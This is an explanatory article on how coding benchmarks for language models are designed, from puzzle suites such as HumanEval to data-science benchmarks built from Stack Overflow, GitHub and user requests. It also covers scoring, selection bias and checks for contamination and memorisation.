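# Coding benchmarks built from real-world workflows: how they are designed and what the design changes

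## How a coding benchmark works, and why authors left puzzles behind

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with an automatic way to grade the answers. Researchers give the tasks to a language model (an AI system that produces text, including program code), run the code it writes and report the share of tasks solved. The best-known early benchmarks were puzzle suites, which are collections of short, self-contained functions, usually written by hand for the benchmark. Realistic benchmarks take their tasks from code, questions or work that already existed. Several of these cover data science, which includes cleaning tables, fitting statistical models and drawing charts, mostly in the language Python with ready-made libraries such as NumPy and pandas.

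### The parts of a task

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a puzzle suite of 164 tasks. One task asks for a function named `incr_list`, which takes a list of numbers and returns the list with 1 added to each. The *problem description* is everything the model is given: the function's name and argument, one sentence of explanation and two examples, such as `[1, 2, 3]` turning into `[2, 3, 4]`. The *reference solution* is an answer that the authors treat as correct, in this case the single line `return [i + 1 for i in l]`. The *tests* call the model's function on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct outputs. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per task. A single test on `[1, 2, 3]` would not be enough, because a function that always returned `[2, 3, 4]` would pass it.

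The *harness* is the software that builds the prompt, extracts the code from the model's text, runs it and records the result. A model that has finished `incr_list` tends to go on to write another function, so Chen and colleagues cut the text off at markers such as a new `def` or `class` line. They also ran every answer in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment behind a firewall, because model-written code can damage the machine that runs it.

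HumanEval does not use the reference solution to grade answers. Earlier work often scored answers by their similarity to a reference, for instance with BLEU, a machine translation measure that counts shared word sequences. Chen and colleagues decided against this because many different programs can do the same job. For example, a loop that appends each number plus one is as correct as the one-liner. They also found that the BLEU scores of correct and incorrect answers from their own model, Codex, overlapped heavily.

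### Counting successes: pass@k

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. A single answer from Codex had a 0.9 probability of passing the tests for `incr_list`, but a 0.005 probability for a function that unscrambles an encoded string.

The usual score, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k answers to a task passes all its tests. Chen and colleagues estimate it by generating n answers, where n is at least k, and counting the c answers that pass:

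pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is therefore the chance that k answers drawn from the n are all failures. The score for the whole benchmark is the average over its tasks.

Suppose a model writes ten answers to a task and three pass. Seven of the ten fail, so pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 0.30. There are 120 ways to pick three answers from the ten, and 35 of them contain only failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 35/120, or 0.71. Computing pass@3 from the 30% success rate as 1 − 0.7³ gives 0.66, but Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. They used the first method, with 200 answers per task.

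A pass@k score with a large k poorly reflects everyday use, because it counts a task as solved if any of the k answers passes the tests, and people who ask for code seldom have tests to find that answer. A version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one answer per task. With a hundred answers per task, it solved 77.5% when the tests were used to pick the answer, but only 44.5% when the model's own confidence was used instead. Pass@1 is therefore usually the score to compare.

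### From hand-written functions to code on GitHub

MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) appeared a month after HumanEval. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers who knew basic Python to write 974 small tasks, each with a description of about one sentence, a solution and three tests. The model sees the tests as part of the description. In a random sample of 100 tasks, 58% were mathematical and 43% involved processing lists (a task could count as both). Some tasks were poorly specified, such as one that asked only for the number of squares in a rectangle, so the researchers checked and edited a subset by hand. On 100 tasks that exist in both versions, the same model scored 63% with the original versions and 79% with the edited ones.

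In *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) collected 10,000 problems from contest and practice sites such as Codeforces and Kattis. The problems range from counting the vowels in a string to tasks at the level of international olympiads. Although they existed before the benchmark, they were only exercises whose answers nobody needed, so APPS is a puzzle benchmark.

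The move to data science began with teaching material. Chandel, Clement and colleagues (2022), in *Training and Evaluating a Jupyter Notebook Data Science Assistant*, built DSP (Data Science Problems) from university exercises in notebooks, which are documents that mix text, code and output. Lai, Li and colleagues (2022), in *DS-1000*, adapted questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers ask each other for help. Ouyang, Huang and colleagues, in *DSCodeBench*, a paper for the AAAI conference of 2026, started from code on GitHub, where programmers store and share their projects. Their paper includes a comparison of benchmarks, from which these rows come:

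| Benchmark | Source | Tasks | Lines per solution | Words per description | Tests per task | Libraries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Hand-written | 164 | 6.3 | 23.0 | 7.1 | – |
| MBPP | Hand-written | 974 | 6.7 | 15.7 | 3.0 | – |
| APPS | Hand-written | 10,000 | 18.0 | 293.2 | 13.2 | – |
| DSP | Notebooks | 1,119 | 4.5 | 71.9 | 2.1 | 8 |
| DS-1000 | Stack Overflow | 1,000 | 3.6 | 140.0 | 1.6 | 7 |
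| DSCodeBench | GitHub | 1,000 | 22.5 | 474.0 | 200 (default) | 10 |

A few entries need correcting. HumanEval has 7.7 tests per task by its authors' count, not 7.1. "Hand-written" is an odd label for APPS, for which Lai and colleagues use "competitions". DS-1000 has 1.6 tests per task, not the 2.1 that Ouyang and colleagues give in their running text, which is DSP's figure.

A task's length is a poor guide to its realism. APPS has long descriptions and long solutions, but it consists of contest problems. DS-1000 comes from questions that working programmers asked, yet its solutions are the shortest in the table because one call to the right library function is often enough. The test counts can't be compared directly as a measure of strictness, because people wrote the 1.6 tests per task in DS-1000 one at a time, whereas a script generates the 200 in DSCodeBench from random inputs.

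### The case against puzzles

Lai and colleagues argue that contest and interview problems measure a grasp of algorithms rather than everyday programming work. A person with a data problem may paste in broken code, an error message or a few rows of a table next to the result they want. The `incr_list` problem includes none of these. Chandel and colleagues make a similar point about DSP, where 35% of the tasks are in notebooks that need a data file and one exercise often builds on the previous one.

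The word "realistic" has different meanings in these arguments, though. Hendrycks and colleagues applied it to APPS because, they argued, contest-style problems mirror how people assess human programmers. Ouyang and colleagues criticize DS-1000 itself as unrealistic, because they consider its solutions easy, one-off snippets unlike the code in real projects. A benchmark can have a real question with a tiny answer, or real code with a description that someone wrote afterwards, so it helps to ask which part is real. Plainly worded puzzles also have some merit. Austin and colleagues argue that contest problems hide the algorithm behind their wording, and that a plain, literal description better tests the ability to write and understand code.

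According to Lai and colleagues, puzzles dominated coding benchmarks because it was easier to get tests for them. A benchmark needs tests to grade programs by running them, and the best general way to get tests is to have experts write them by hand, which is slow. Contests already come with tests, so most authors who wanted tests used contest problems and interview questions. Most of those who studied real-world programs relied on measures of textual similarity, which are unreliable. Lai and colleagues call this a streetlight effect, after the joke about the man who looks for his lost keys under the lamp because the light is better there. They fear that it draws researchers to problems that are "easy to evaluate but not useful in practice".

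APPS fits this account well because its 131,777 tests came with the problems. HumanEval and MBPP fit it less neatly, since people wrote their tests from scratch, but those tests were easy to write because the inputs were simple. A test for `incr_list` needs only a list of numbers, while a test for data-science code may need a table, a square matrix or a trained classifier. Lai and colleagues say these more complex inputs are why data-science benchmarks have so few tests per task.

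Realistic benchmarks, too, include only the real work that a computer can grade. Chandel and colleagues kept 306 of about 33,000 notebooks because the others would not run or had no tests tied to the student's answer. Lai and colleagues chose questions partly by whether they could grade a solution, and dropped the many that asked for an explanation.

Current models also score so high on puzzle suites that the results no longer separate them. In 2021, Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one answer per task. Current models exceed 90% on both HumanEval and MBPP, according to *You Don't Need Public Tests to Generate Correct Code* (2026). In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) ran Claude Opus 5.5 and the open model Gemma 4 31B on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with about eighty times as many tests. The models scored 96.40% and 96.06%, a difference of about half a task, since each of the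 164 tasks counts for 0.61 percentage points. On contest problems from after July 1, 2026, too recent for either model's training data, the same two models scored 69.82% and 27.68%.

This is an argument for fresh and harder tasks more than for realistic ones, because the top score is also close to the maximum on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from reported problems in real software projects. Kadam gives a top score of 97.00% as of September 2026.

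Another problem is contamination, the presence of benchmark tasks in a model's training data. Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval by hand to avoid it, because their training data covered a large part of GitHub, where more than ten public repositories already held solutions to Codeforces problems. But writing tasks by hand protects them only until they are published. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave HumanEval tasks to four base models (models straight from their initial training on bulk text) and switched off the rule that normally ends an answer. One, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, answered the task and then wrote out the next HumanEval tasks in order, including a spelling mistake from the original. None of those later tasks were in its prompt.

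Qin and colleagues counted a task as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole description and the whole reference solution. By that rule, 96.3% of HumanEval had leaked into ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base and 73.8% into MiMo-V2.5-Base, compared with 9.1% and 6.7% for the other two models. ERNIE scored 100% on HumanEval, but only 3.66% when every leaked task was marked wrong. The lower score is a floor, since the model might well have solved many of those tasks without having seen them, but the 100% is very weak evidence of coding skill.

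Avoiding contamination is a weak reason to prefer realistic tasks. Questions from Stack Overflow and code from GitHub were on the web before anyone made a benchmark of them, so if anything they start out more exposed than a new puzzle. Kadam notes that OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because of contamination. Benchmark designers need to alter real material to some extent before using it as a test, and both Lai and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues did so.

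### Three claims about realism

The case for realistic tasks contains three separate claims, any of which could be true without the others: that realism lowers scores, that it makes scores more valid, and that it changes which model scores highest. Ouyang and colleagues describe their benchmark as more challenging, more realistic and more trustworthy, which can make these claims sound like one.

The claim that realism lowers scores is the easiest to check and the least informative. In Ouyang and colleagues' runs, GPT-4o solved 45.1% of DS-1000 and 39.2% of DSCodeBench. A drop like this may mean that the work is harder, that the descriptions are vague, or that the tests reject good answers. Cleaning up the tasks in MBPP was enough to move a score by 16 points. The main comparisons also use models that are old by now, Codex in DS-1000 and GPT-4o and its contemporaries in DSCodeBench, so their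 scores do not describe current systems, though they can still show the effect of a change in design.

A benchmark is valid if a high score means that the model can do the work in question, which the score alone cannot show. At a minimum, code that passes the tests should be correct, but wrong code can pass when there are few tests. Some APPS tasks have only two. Hendrycks and colleagues inspected the 12 answers from one model that passed the tests on such tasks, and found that 8 were wrong. They judged this tolerable because 8 errors are under 1% of all the two-test tasks. But how reliable a pass is depends on the share of passing answers that are wrong, which here was two thirds.

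Whether realism reorders models is the question for someone who has to choose one. If every model loses twenty points and keeps its place, a puzzle suite would have picked the same winner at a fraction of the cost. The usual yardstick is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the models on two benchmarks and ignores the scores themselves. Rank the m models on each benchmark, take the difference d between each model's two ranks, and compute

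ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

The formula holds when no two models tie. A value of 1 means the models rank in the same order on both benchmarks, and −1 means the order is reversed. Kadam's single-answer results for four models serve as an example. The contests are those from after July 1, 2026, and DeepSWE has 113 long, newly written tasks set in existing software projects. Ranks are in parentheses.

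| Model | HumanEval+ | Recent contests | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.40% (1) | 69.82% (1) | 75.17% (1) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.06% (2) | 27.68% (2) | 15.53% (3) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 89.16% (3) | 22.99% (3) | 10.17% (4) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.27% (4) | 21.94% (4) | 17.96% (2) |

Every model scores 27 to 68 points lower on the contests than on HumanEval+, but the ranking stays the same, so the rank correlation ρ is 1. The contests are also puzzles, so scores can fall sharply without realistic tasks. Between HumanEval+ and DeepSWE, the models' ranks differ by 0, 1, 1 and 2. The squares of these differences add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/60 = 0.4.

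That is weak evidence that realistic tasks reorder models. The whole change comes from gpt-oss-120b moving up two places, and its lead over Gemma 4 31B on DeepSWE is 2.4 points, or fewer than three tasks. With only four models, swapping two neighbours lowers ρ from 1 to 0.8, and two random orderings would agree perfectly one time in 24.

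## Turning real questions and code into test tasks

A Stack Overflow question or a GitHub function can't serve as a benchmark task unchanged, because it usually lacks the data needed to run it and often has no single right answer. Benchmark designers add what is missing and drop the material they can't complete. Both steps affect how closely a score reflects real work.

### DS-1000: from popular questions to runnable tasks

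Lai and colleagues collected Stack Overflow questions by library tag, such as "NumPy", removed duplicates, and kept those with at least one vote, 1,000 views and an accepted answer. This left 26,248 questions for pandas alone. Older questions have had more time to collect votes, so the thresholds for pandas and TensorFlow depended on the year. A pandas question from 2011 needed 50 votes and 5,000 views, while one from 2022 needed one vote and 1,000 views. The team then randomly sampled 4,500 of the remaining questions, with 1,000 each for NumPy, pandas and the plotting library Matplotlib, and fewer for each of the other four libraries.

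After the random sampling, annotators scored each question in the pool on five points: whether it included example inputs and outputs, whether a model would find it hard, whether it was useful in practice, whether its description was clear, and whether they could test an answer. The team ranked the questions by their combined scores and took the top 451, about a tenth of the pool. The team dropped more than half of the questions because they asked for an explanation. It also dropped questions about hardware, software errors and exact running times, but kept some in which the asker's own code had produced an error message.

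DS-1000 favours questions that the annotators expected models to get wrong, so a model's score is not an estimate of how many Stack Overflow questions it could answer.

Next, the annotators made each question runnable. One asker had a pandas table and wanted the names of the columns that contain the word "spike" but are not exactly "spike". The annotators added lines that import pandas, create the table and set the search word. They also named the answer variable `result` so that the test code can find it. The highest-voted reply on Stack Overflow selects every column with "spike" in its name, including any column named exactly "spike". The annotators corrected this in the reference solution and added a test for it.

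The Matplotlib tasks in DS-1000 differ the most from the questions people posted. Many of those questions relied on a picture of the desired chart, which the code models of 2022 could not read, so the team rewrote them as short instructions such as "Plot y over x and show blue dashed grid lines". The Matplotlib descriptions average 21 words, compared with 185 for pandas.

The 451 questions became 1,000 tasks because the annotators also wrote 549 variants. Of these, 387 are changes meant to stop models from answering from memory, and 162 are deliberately harder versions. Many tasks therefore share a source question. The 45 TensorFlow tasks, for example, come from only 17 questions. A model that misreads one question may fail several tasks, so the scores are less certain than they would be with 1,000 unrelated tasks.

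Five of the authors, all computer science students, spent about 1,200 hours on the whole process, or 2.7 hours per original question. At least three people reviewed each task. Few teams have the time to repeat that for a larger benchmark, and DSCodeBench used scripts and language models for most of the work.

### DSCodeBench: from GitHub code to a described function

Ouyang and colleagues worked in the opposite direction. They looked for code first and added the question afterwards.

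They started their search from what they call seed code, which they took from the reference solutions in DS-1000 and the top answers to as many as 500 popular Stack Overflow questions per library. They split this code into single lines and searched GitHub for each line. In the paper's main example, a two-line PyTorch snippet that computes a cross-entropy loss, a common measure of a classifier's error, led to a function named `contrastive_loss` that contains the same call. After the team removed duplicates and files in other languages, 807,198 candidates remained.

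DSCodeBench takes its code from GitHub, but the search terms used to find that code came from Stack Overflow and partly from DS-1000. Code built on library calls that people seldom ask about was therefore unlikely to be included.

A search result is only a fragment, so a script had to fill in the missing code. The script found the original file and parsed it into an abstract syntax tree, which represents a program as nested parts (for example, a function contains an assignment, which contains a call). The script used the tree to trace the names in the fragment and copy the imports, starting values and helper functions the fragment needed. If it could not trace a name, it made that name an argument of the function.

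The script also converted methods, which are functions that belong to a class and can use data stored there, into standalone functions. For example, a method that reads a stored setting `self.T` would become a function with an extra argument `T`. When the main code returned nothing, the script made it return the last variable. It also deleted all file operations so that a task would not depend on anything outside its own code.

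Then came the filters. Ouyang and colleagues give the number of remaining candidates at four points:

| Step | What drops out | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| Search GitHub for each seed line | Duplicates and files not in Python | 807,198 |
| Run the rebuilt code by itself | Code that still depends on something missing | – |
| Require at least 10 GitHub stars | Code from little-noticed projects | – |
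| Require at least three library calls | Very simple code | – |
| Run the code on inputs from a language model, with up to five rounds of ten inputs | Code for which no input works | 7,623 |
| Have a model write a script that generates test inputs, with up to five rounds of repair | Code for which some inputs still cause errors | 2,407 |
| Assemble and edit the final set | No stated rule | 1,000 |

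About one candidate in 800 became a task. The authors use stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like, as a sign of quality. But much data-science code is written for one report or client and probably attracts few stars, so the filter is likely to favour shared tools and well-known research code over everyday analysis.

Whether a function passes the two steps that run the code depends on the language model as well as on the function itself. If a function needs an unusual kind of trained classifier as input and the model can't construct one within five rounds, the function drops out, however good and typical it is. Functions that accept plain arrays of numbers pass much more easily. For example, the input script for `contrastive_loss` only has to produce two random arrays of matching width and one random number.

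Ouyang and colleagues (preprint, May 2025) also wanted every generated input to run without errors, so they removed code that deliberately raises errors or replaced it with a default, such as returning `None`, Python's value for "nothing". A function that used to stop with an error message when two columns differed in length might now return `None`. Programmers write such error messages because, in an actual analysis, a silent `None` could cause trouble much later.

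At this stage the code had no question attached, so a language model wrote one from the code. It produced an introduction, the function's name and arguments, the logic of the solution, and the input and output formats. The model's examples often disagreed with what the code did, so the team generated examples by running the code. Four authors then checked and edited all the parts. Ouyang and colleagues at one point call these descriptions "human-written", although a model drafted them.

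### How much of the workflow survives

Ouyang and colleagues describe each problem as a "substantial, end-to-end data science task", which is hard to reconcile with their pipeline. An analysis normally begins by loading data and ends with a saved table, chart or model, but their script deletes the file operations at both ends. It also removes the stored data that connects one method with another. They report leaving out some highly complex or multi-file projects and acknowledge that the benchmark mainly covers single functions and single files.

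Turning code into a test task also removes the design decisions. Whoever wrote `contrastive_loss` had to choose how to compare two sets of vectors. A model taking the test is told to normalize both sets, compute their dot products and apply the cross-entropy loss, so it only has to turn those steps into PyTorch code.

The test task keeps only the middle of the workflow, a function that combines several library calls in roughly the way a real project did. This is still useful because a model can get the shape of an array wrong between two steps, which can hardly happen in a one-line answer. The published paper lists error handling, logic spread over several functions and project-level tasks as future work.

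DS-1000 loses less of the original workflow when questions are turned into test tasks, partly because much of it is already gone. People who ask for help online tend to cut their problem down to a small example before they post it. Still, the questions in DS-1000 came from people who needed an answer, whereas nobody ever asked the questions in DSCodeBench.

### NaturalCodeBench and DSP: requests and homework

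Other designers kept the file operations. *NaturalCodeBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) started from requests typed into CodeGeeX, an online coding service, by users who had agreed to research use. One user had a folder of files with the daily temperatures of different cities in 2022 and wanted a new file with each city's highest temperature and its date, including every date in case of a tie. One test creates a temporary folder with three days of data for a made-up city, runs the model's function and compares the new file with the expected text.

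Tests like this take more work. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 draft the reference solutions and tests, which programmers then corrected. GPT-4 could not reliably produce the input files, so people had to make some of them, and tasks with files had fewer tests than the others.

To see how much time the drafts saved, the team asked five programmers to build the same five tasks by hand and then with GPT-4's help. The average time fell from 176 to 40 minutes. Some of that saving probably came from practice, since everyone did the manual round first.

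GPT-3.5 first checked each request against a set of yes-or-no conditions: the request had to contain a task, its input and output types had to be easy to identify, and nothing could be random or uncertain. People then reviewed the remaining requests by similar criteria. More than 80% of the requests failed, leaving 402 tasks, half in Python and half in Java. Some rejected requests only asked what a built-in function does, and others did not make clear what the user wanted.

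The ban on randomness is a serious loss for data science, where people routinely draw samples and train models from random starting points. It also wasn't strictly necessary, because some random outputs can be tested if the designers are willing to put in more work. For example, one DS-1000 task asks for random numbers that follow a particular distribution, and Lai and colleagues grade it with a statistical test of whether the model's numbers and the reference numbers could come from the same distribution.

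The need for testable tasks also shaped the mix of subjects in NaturalCodeBench. Data science accounts for 100 of the 402 tasks, but front-end work, meaning the parts of a website that visitors see, accounts for only 14. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test the building of interfaces or web services, although people often ask for both. One of the 14 tasks asks for code that replaces certain markers in a string with HTML tags. It could be included because it is text processing, which a test can check by comparing two strings.

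NaturalCodeBench uses real requests, with solutions drafted by GPT-4. DSCodeBench starts from real code, and a model drafted the requests. In DSP, people wrote both the questions and the solutions. Chandel and colleagues collected it from homework notebooks that students had uploaded to GitHub. These notebooks contain an instructor's questions, each followed by the student's solution and then the instructor's tests.

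Most of the original 33,000 notebooks were excluded because they would not run. Only 2,134 ran in a standard Python installation with their data available and no cell taking more than ten minutes. The 306 notebooks in the final set come from 69 of the original 448 repositories. When the team sorted a sample of 50 tasks by hand, about 40% were maths problems, such as computing a derivative, and only 20% were data science in the narrow sense of working with tables. Homework is an easy source of complete tasks, but instructors set those tasks for practice.

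### DevBench: real usage, invented code

A company that runs a coding tool knows far more about what programmers do than public websites show, but it can't simply publish its users' code. In *DevBench*, Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this problem at Microsoft. They had records of over one billion interactions with code completion, in which a model suggests the next piece of code and the programmer accepts, edits or rejects it. They used these records to decide what kinds of task to include, then had language models write the tasks.

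The team first sampled 50,000 completions, giving extra weight to those that programmers had rejected or heavily edited. Three researchers labelled 3,000 of them, 500 for each of six programming languages, by situation and type of failure. Their agreement on the main label was 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They derived six categories from the labels, such as correct use of a library or completion with very little surrounding code. Each category had to cover at least 5% of the poorly received completions in four or more languages. The team also had to be able to isolate it in a self-contained task, which excluded work that depends on a whole project.

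GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 then wrote 2,052 candidate tasks. Automatic checks removed 89 that did not run and 41 that were too similar to existing benchmarks, and reviewers rejected another 122, leaving 1,800. However, Kumarappan and colleagues also state that they regenerated rejected tasks until they passed. Some replacement or trimming seems likely, because the final set has exactly 50 tasks for every combination of language and category, which rejections alone would be unlikely to produce.

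The C++ library tasks are linked to real usage only indirectly. The published prompt gives the model no example from the records. It contains an instruction to write a scenario that reflects them and a list of suitable features, from sorting with a custom rule to specialized tools for handling memory. It also requires each task to involve at least two constraints from the surrounding code and the hidden tests to include an edge case that no comment mentions, so the difficulty comes partly from the instructions.

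Two reviewers judged each task and decided whether its code looked real. Their most common reason for rejection, at 32%, was that the code was too simple or "textbook-perfect". This check is sensible, but outsiders can't repeat it against the original code, which remains private.

DevBench therefore falls between a puzzle suite and a realistic benchmark. Real work guided the choice of what to test, but the tasks themselves are new. Each of the six languages has 300 tasks, even though Python and JavaScript make up about 55% of the recorded completions. Kumarappan and colleagues say they wanted a balanced diagnostic tool. A DevBench score does not measure the share of a model's suggestions that programmers would accept.

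### The selection problem

The work that a computer can grade is not a random sample of the work that people do, and a simple equation shows how much this can matter. Let g be the share of real requests that a benchmark can grade, s a model's success rate on those requests, and u its success rate on the rest. Then

overall success = g × s + (1 − g) × u

The benchmark measures only s. Zhang and colleagues kept less than 20% of their requests, so take g = 0.2, and suppose a model solves half of the tasks. Its overall success rate could be anywhere from 10%, if it fails at everything else, to 90%, if it handles everything else. Both extremes are unrealistic, and for a vague request "success" might mean asking the user a good question. But adding more tasks of the same kind would only improve the estimate of s, not narrow the range.

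The same arithmetic applies to rankings. Suppose model A solves 50% of the gradable requests and model B solves 40%. Because only a fifth of the requests are gradable, A's ten-point lead adds just two points to its overall score. B would be the better choice if it scored more than 2.5 points higher than A on the other four fifths. Nobody knows how often this happens, because these benchmarks have no scores for the requests they dropped.

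It is unclear whether the selection raises or lowers scores. Clear wording and a definite answer probably make the selected tasks easier than the average request. But DS-1000 favours questions that seemed hard for models, DSCodeBench requires at least three library calls, and DevBench concentrates on suggestions that programmers disliked. The different filters used for DS-1000 and DSCodeBench are another reason not to conclude from GPT-4o's lower score on DSCodeBench that code from GitHub is harder than questions from Stack Overflow.

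Averaging the results of several benchmarks doesn't solve the problem either, because their filters tend to remove the same kinds of tasks. Most tend to exclude vague requests and work that depends on a whole project. A model that is unusually good at working out what a confused user wants would get little credit for it on any of the five.

Some of this filtering is reasonable. A test that rejects correct answers does more harm than a missing task, and a coding benchmark can fairly leave out questions that don't call for code, which were the largest group that DS-1000 lost. Benchmark authors could measure the rest of the gap. They could draw 100 of the discarded requests at random, collect a model's answers and have people grade them. A sample of that size would estimate u with a margin of error of about ten points either way. In the example above, that would shrink the range for overall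 success from 80 points to about 16.

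## Keeping memorised answers from counting as skill

The page for a popular Stack Overflow question usually includes an accepted answer, and people copy both the question and the answer to other sites and into their own code. A model trained on such a page can pass the matching benchmark task by repeating the answer. This risk is especially high for the popular questions in DS-1000, because people have probably copied them most.

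Memorised answers distort a ranking when some models have memorised more than others. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share c of the tasks and solves a share s of the rest by skill. Then

score = c + (1 − c) × s

A model that has memorised no answers and solves 50% of the tasks scores 50%. A weaker model that has memorised a fifth of the answers and solves 40% of the remaining tasks scores higher, at 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 52%.

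### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to look for the benchmark in a model's training data, but few developers publish that data. In *LessLeak-Bench*, Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025) used StarCoder, an open code model whose training data is public. They compared the tasks of 83 benchmarks with the Python, Java and C/C++ files in that data, all from GitHub. A program flagged similar pairs, and programmers then judged whether each was a true duplicate.

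They found 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified, 1.8% of HumanEval and none of DS-1000 in the training data. All of QuixBugs, a set of 40 faulty programs, was there because the data contained a copy of its repository. Their 10.8% for APPS looks like an error, since they count 108 leaked tasks out of 10,000, which is 1.1%.

The zero for DS-1000 is weaker evidence than it seems, because Zhou and colleagues did not search Stack Overflow itself and their program could easily miss a short answer inside a long file. The program used Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of word pairs that two texts share by the number that occur in either, and it flagged results above 0.7. If a three-line answer has 30 distinct word pairs and sits inside a file with 3,000, the similarity is only 0.01.

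The result also applies only to StarCoder and models trained on the same data. Almost none of HumanEval had leaked into StarCoder, but Qin and colleagues found that almost all of it had leaked into ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base.

To see how much leaks matter, Zhou and colleagues ran the 7-billion-parameter StarCoder on APPS. Its success rate with a single answer was 4.4% on the leaked test tasks and 0.9% on the others. This is weak evidence, because the published figures are consistent with just six passes in 135 attempts at the leaked tasks (three attempts at each of 45 tasks). The leaked tasks may also have been easier. A fairer test would take one task and change only the part that a model could have memorised.

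### Changing the question: numpy-100 and DS-1000

Lai and colleagues ran a test of this kind while building DS-1000. They used numpy-100, a collection of 100 short NumPy exercises with solutions, which GitHub users had copied to their own accounts more than 4,700 times. The team selected 20 exercises, wrote a test for each, and collected ten answers to each from Codex-002, the best model in their study.

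One exercise asks for the position (x, y, z) of the 100th element in an array of shape 6 × 7 × 8. The solution is `np.unravel_index(99, (6,7,8))`, with 99 instead of 100 because Python counts from zero. The team made two types of change, or perturbation:

- A *surface perturbation* changes the wording or the surrounding code but leaves the solution the same. For example, the new version starts by saying "I have an array" of that shape, and then asks for the index of the 100th element.
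- A *semantic perturbation* changes the solution but is meant to keep the difficulty the same. Here, the new version asks for the 99th element, so the correct number in the code is 98.

| Version of the exercises | Codex-002, pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Original | 72.5% |
| Surface perturbation | 50.8% |
| Semantic perturbation | 23.6% |

After a semantic perturbation, Codex-002 still gave the answer to the original exercise in 36% of cases. This is the best evidence of memorisation in the experiment, because a model that had only misunderstood the question could go wrong in many ways and would be unlikely to give an answer that exactly fits the published version.

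In the array exercise, though, the old answer could also come from an ordinary mistake, because a programmer who forgot that Python counts from zero would write 99 for the 99th element. Replacing "max" with "min", another of the team's changes, avoids this problem.

The drop of almost 22 points after rewording is harder to interpret, because Codex-002 may have recalled solutions by their exact wording or may have been sensitive to wording and format in general. In some of the surface perturbations, it had to complete a function instead of a plain script. Rewording exercises that had never been published could separate the two explanations. If scores fell just as far, memorisation would not be the cause. Either way, 72.5% overstates how well the model would have served users who asked for the same things in their own words.

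The drops were smaller on DS-1000 itself:

| Change to the DS-1000 tasks | Before | After | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface perturbation | 53.2% | 49.8% | 3.4 |
| Semantic perturbation | 47.2% | 38.2% | 9.0 |
| Deliberately harder rewrite | 46.8% | 21.0% | 25.8 |

Lai and colleagues think that Codex-002 had memorised some Stack Overflow answers, but fewer than numpy-100 solutions, because fewer copies of them are online. That is plausible, but each row compares a different subset of questions, and some subsets are tiny. The largest drop from semantic perturbation was 34.6 points, in PyTorch, which has only 11 such tasks, so the drop amounts to about four tasks. In pandas, which has 88, scores fell by 3.6 points, and in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, they rose by 3.1 points.

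Some semantic perturbations probably also made the tasks harder. One original task was to merge four rows of text into a single row, "abc, def, ghi, jkl". The perturbed version requires the same pieces in reverse order, which takes an extra step. Part of the 9-point drop may therefore come from the added difficulty.

The third row of the table is weak evidence about memorisation because the team deliberately made those tasks harder, so that better models would have room to score higher. One rewrite replaces "highest" with "lowest" and changes the shape of the output. Another requires the model to interpret the result of a statistical test as well as run it.

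Perturbing a task takes a lot of work. To turn a question about the minimum into one about the maximum, the annotators had to find every "smallest" and "minimum" in the text, then update the code, the reference solution and the tests. They also checked that the tests for a changed task rejected the old answer, since otherwise a memorised answer would still pass.

The defence doesn't cover 451 of the 1,000 tasks, which still ask the original question even though the paper's introduction describes "perturbing each problem". The variants have also been public since 2022, so newer models may have trained on them. Anyone who runs DS-1000 today could at least report results for the originals and the variants separately. A large gap between scores on the originals and their semantic variants would be a warning sign of memorisation, but a small gap could mean that the model had memorised both.

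### Changing the code: DSCodeBench

Ouyang and colleagues altered the solutions instead of the questions, because their tasks started as GitHub code. According to the published paper, they renamed parameters, changed return types, added or removed lines and restructured the control flow without changing the code's overall function. Their May 2025 preprint mentions the risk of leaks but not these edits. The problem descriptions were also new, so a model could not have seen them next to the original code.

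These changes alter the surface of a task more than what the code must do. The tests check only the output, so a model that has memorised a function from GitHub can pass by reproducing it with the new parameter names given in the description. A new description makes the function harder to recognise, but the memorised logic is still correct.

To show that the defence works, Ouyang and colleagues compared model-written code with the reference solutions and found text similarity below 0.4 and syntax-tree similarity below 0.5. These scores do not rule out that the models had seen the original code, partly because the comparison used the rewritten solutions. The team's edits would have lowered the score of even a word-for-word copy of the GitHub version.

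Wrong answers may also have lowered the similarity figures. Even GPT-4o, the best model in the study, failed most of the tasks, and failed code often looks unlike the reference solution. The paper also gives no baseline, such as the similarity between solutions that two programmers wrote independently.

A model can also benefit from having seen code without copying it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from Django, a public framework for building websites. The tests for one task require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning noted that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1 and included a plan to implement it. Remembering a single name could determine whether the code passes the tests, but it would barely affect a similarity score if the rest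 of the code were new.

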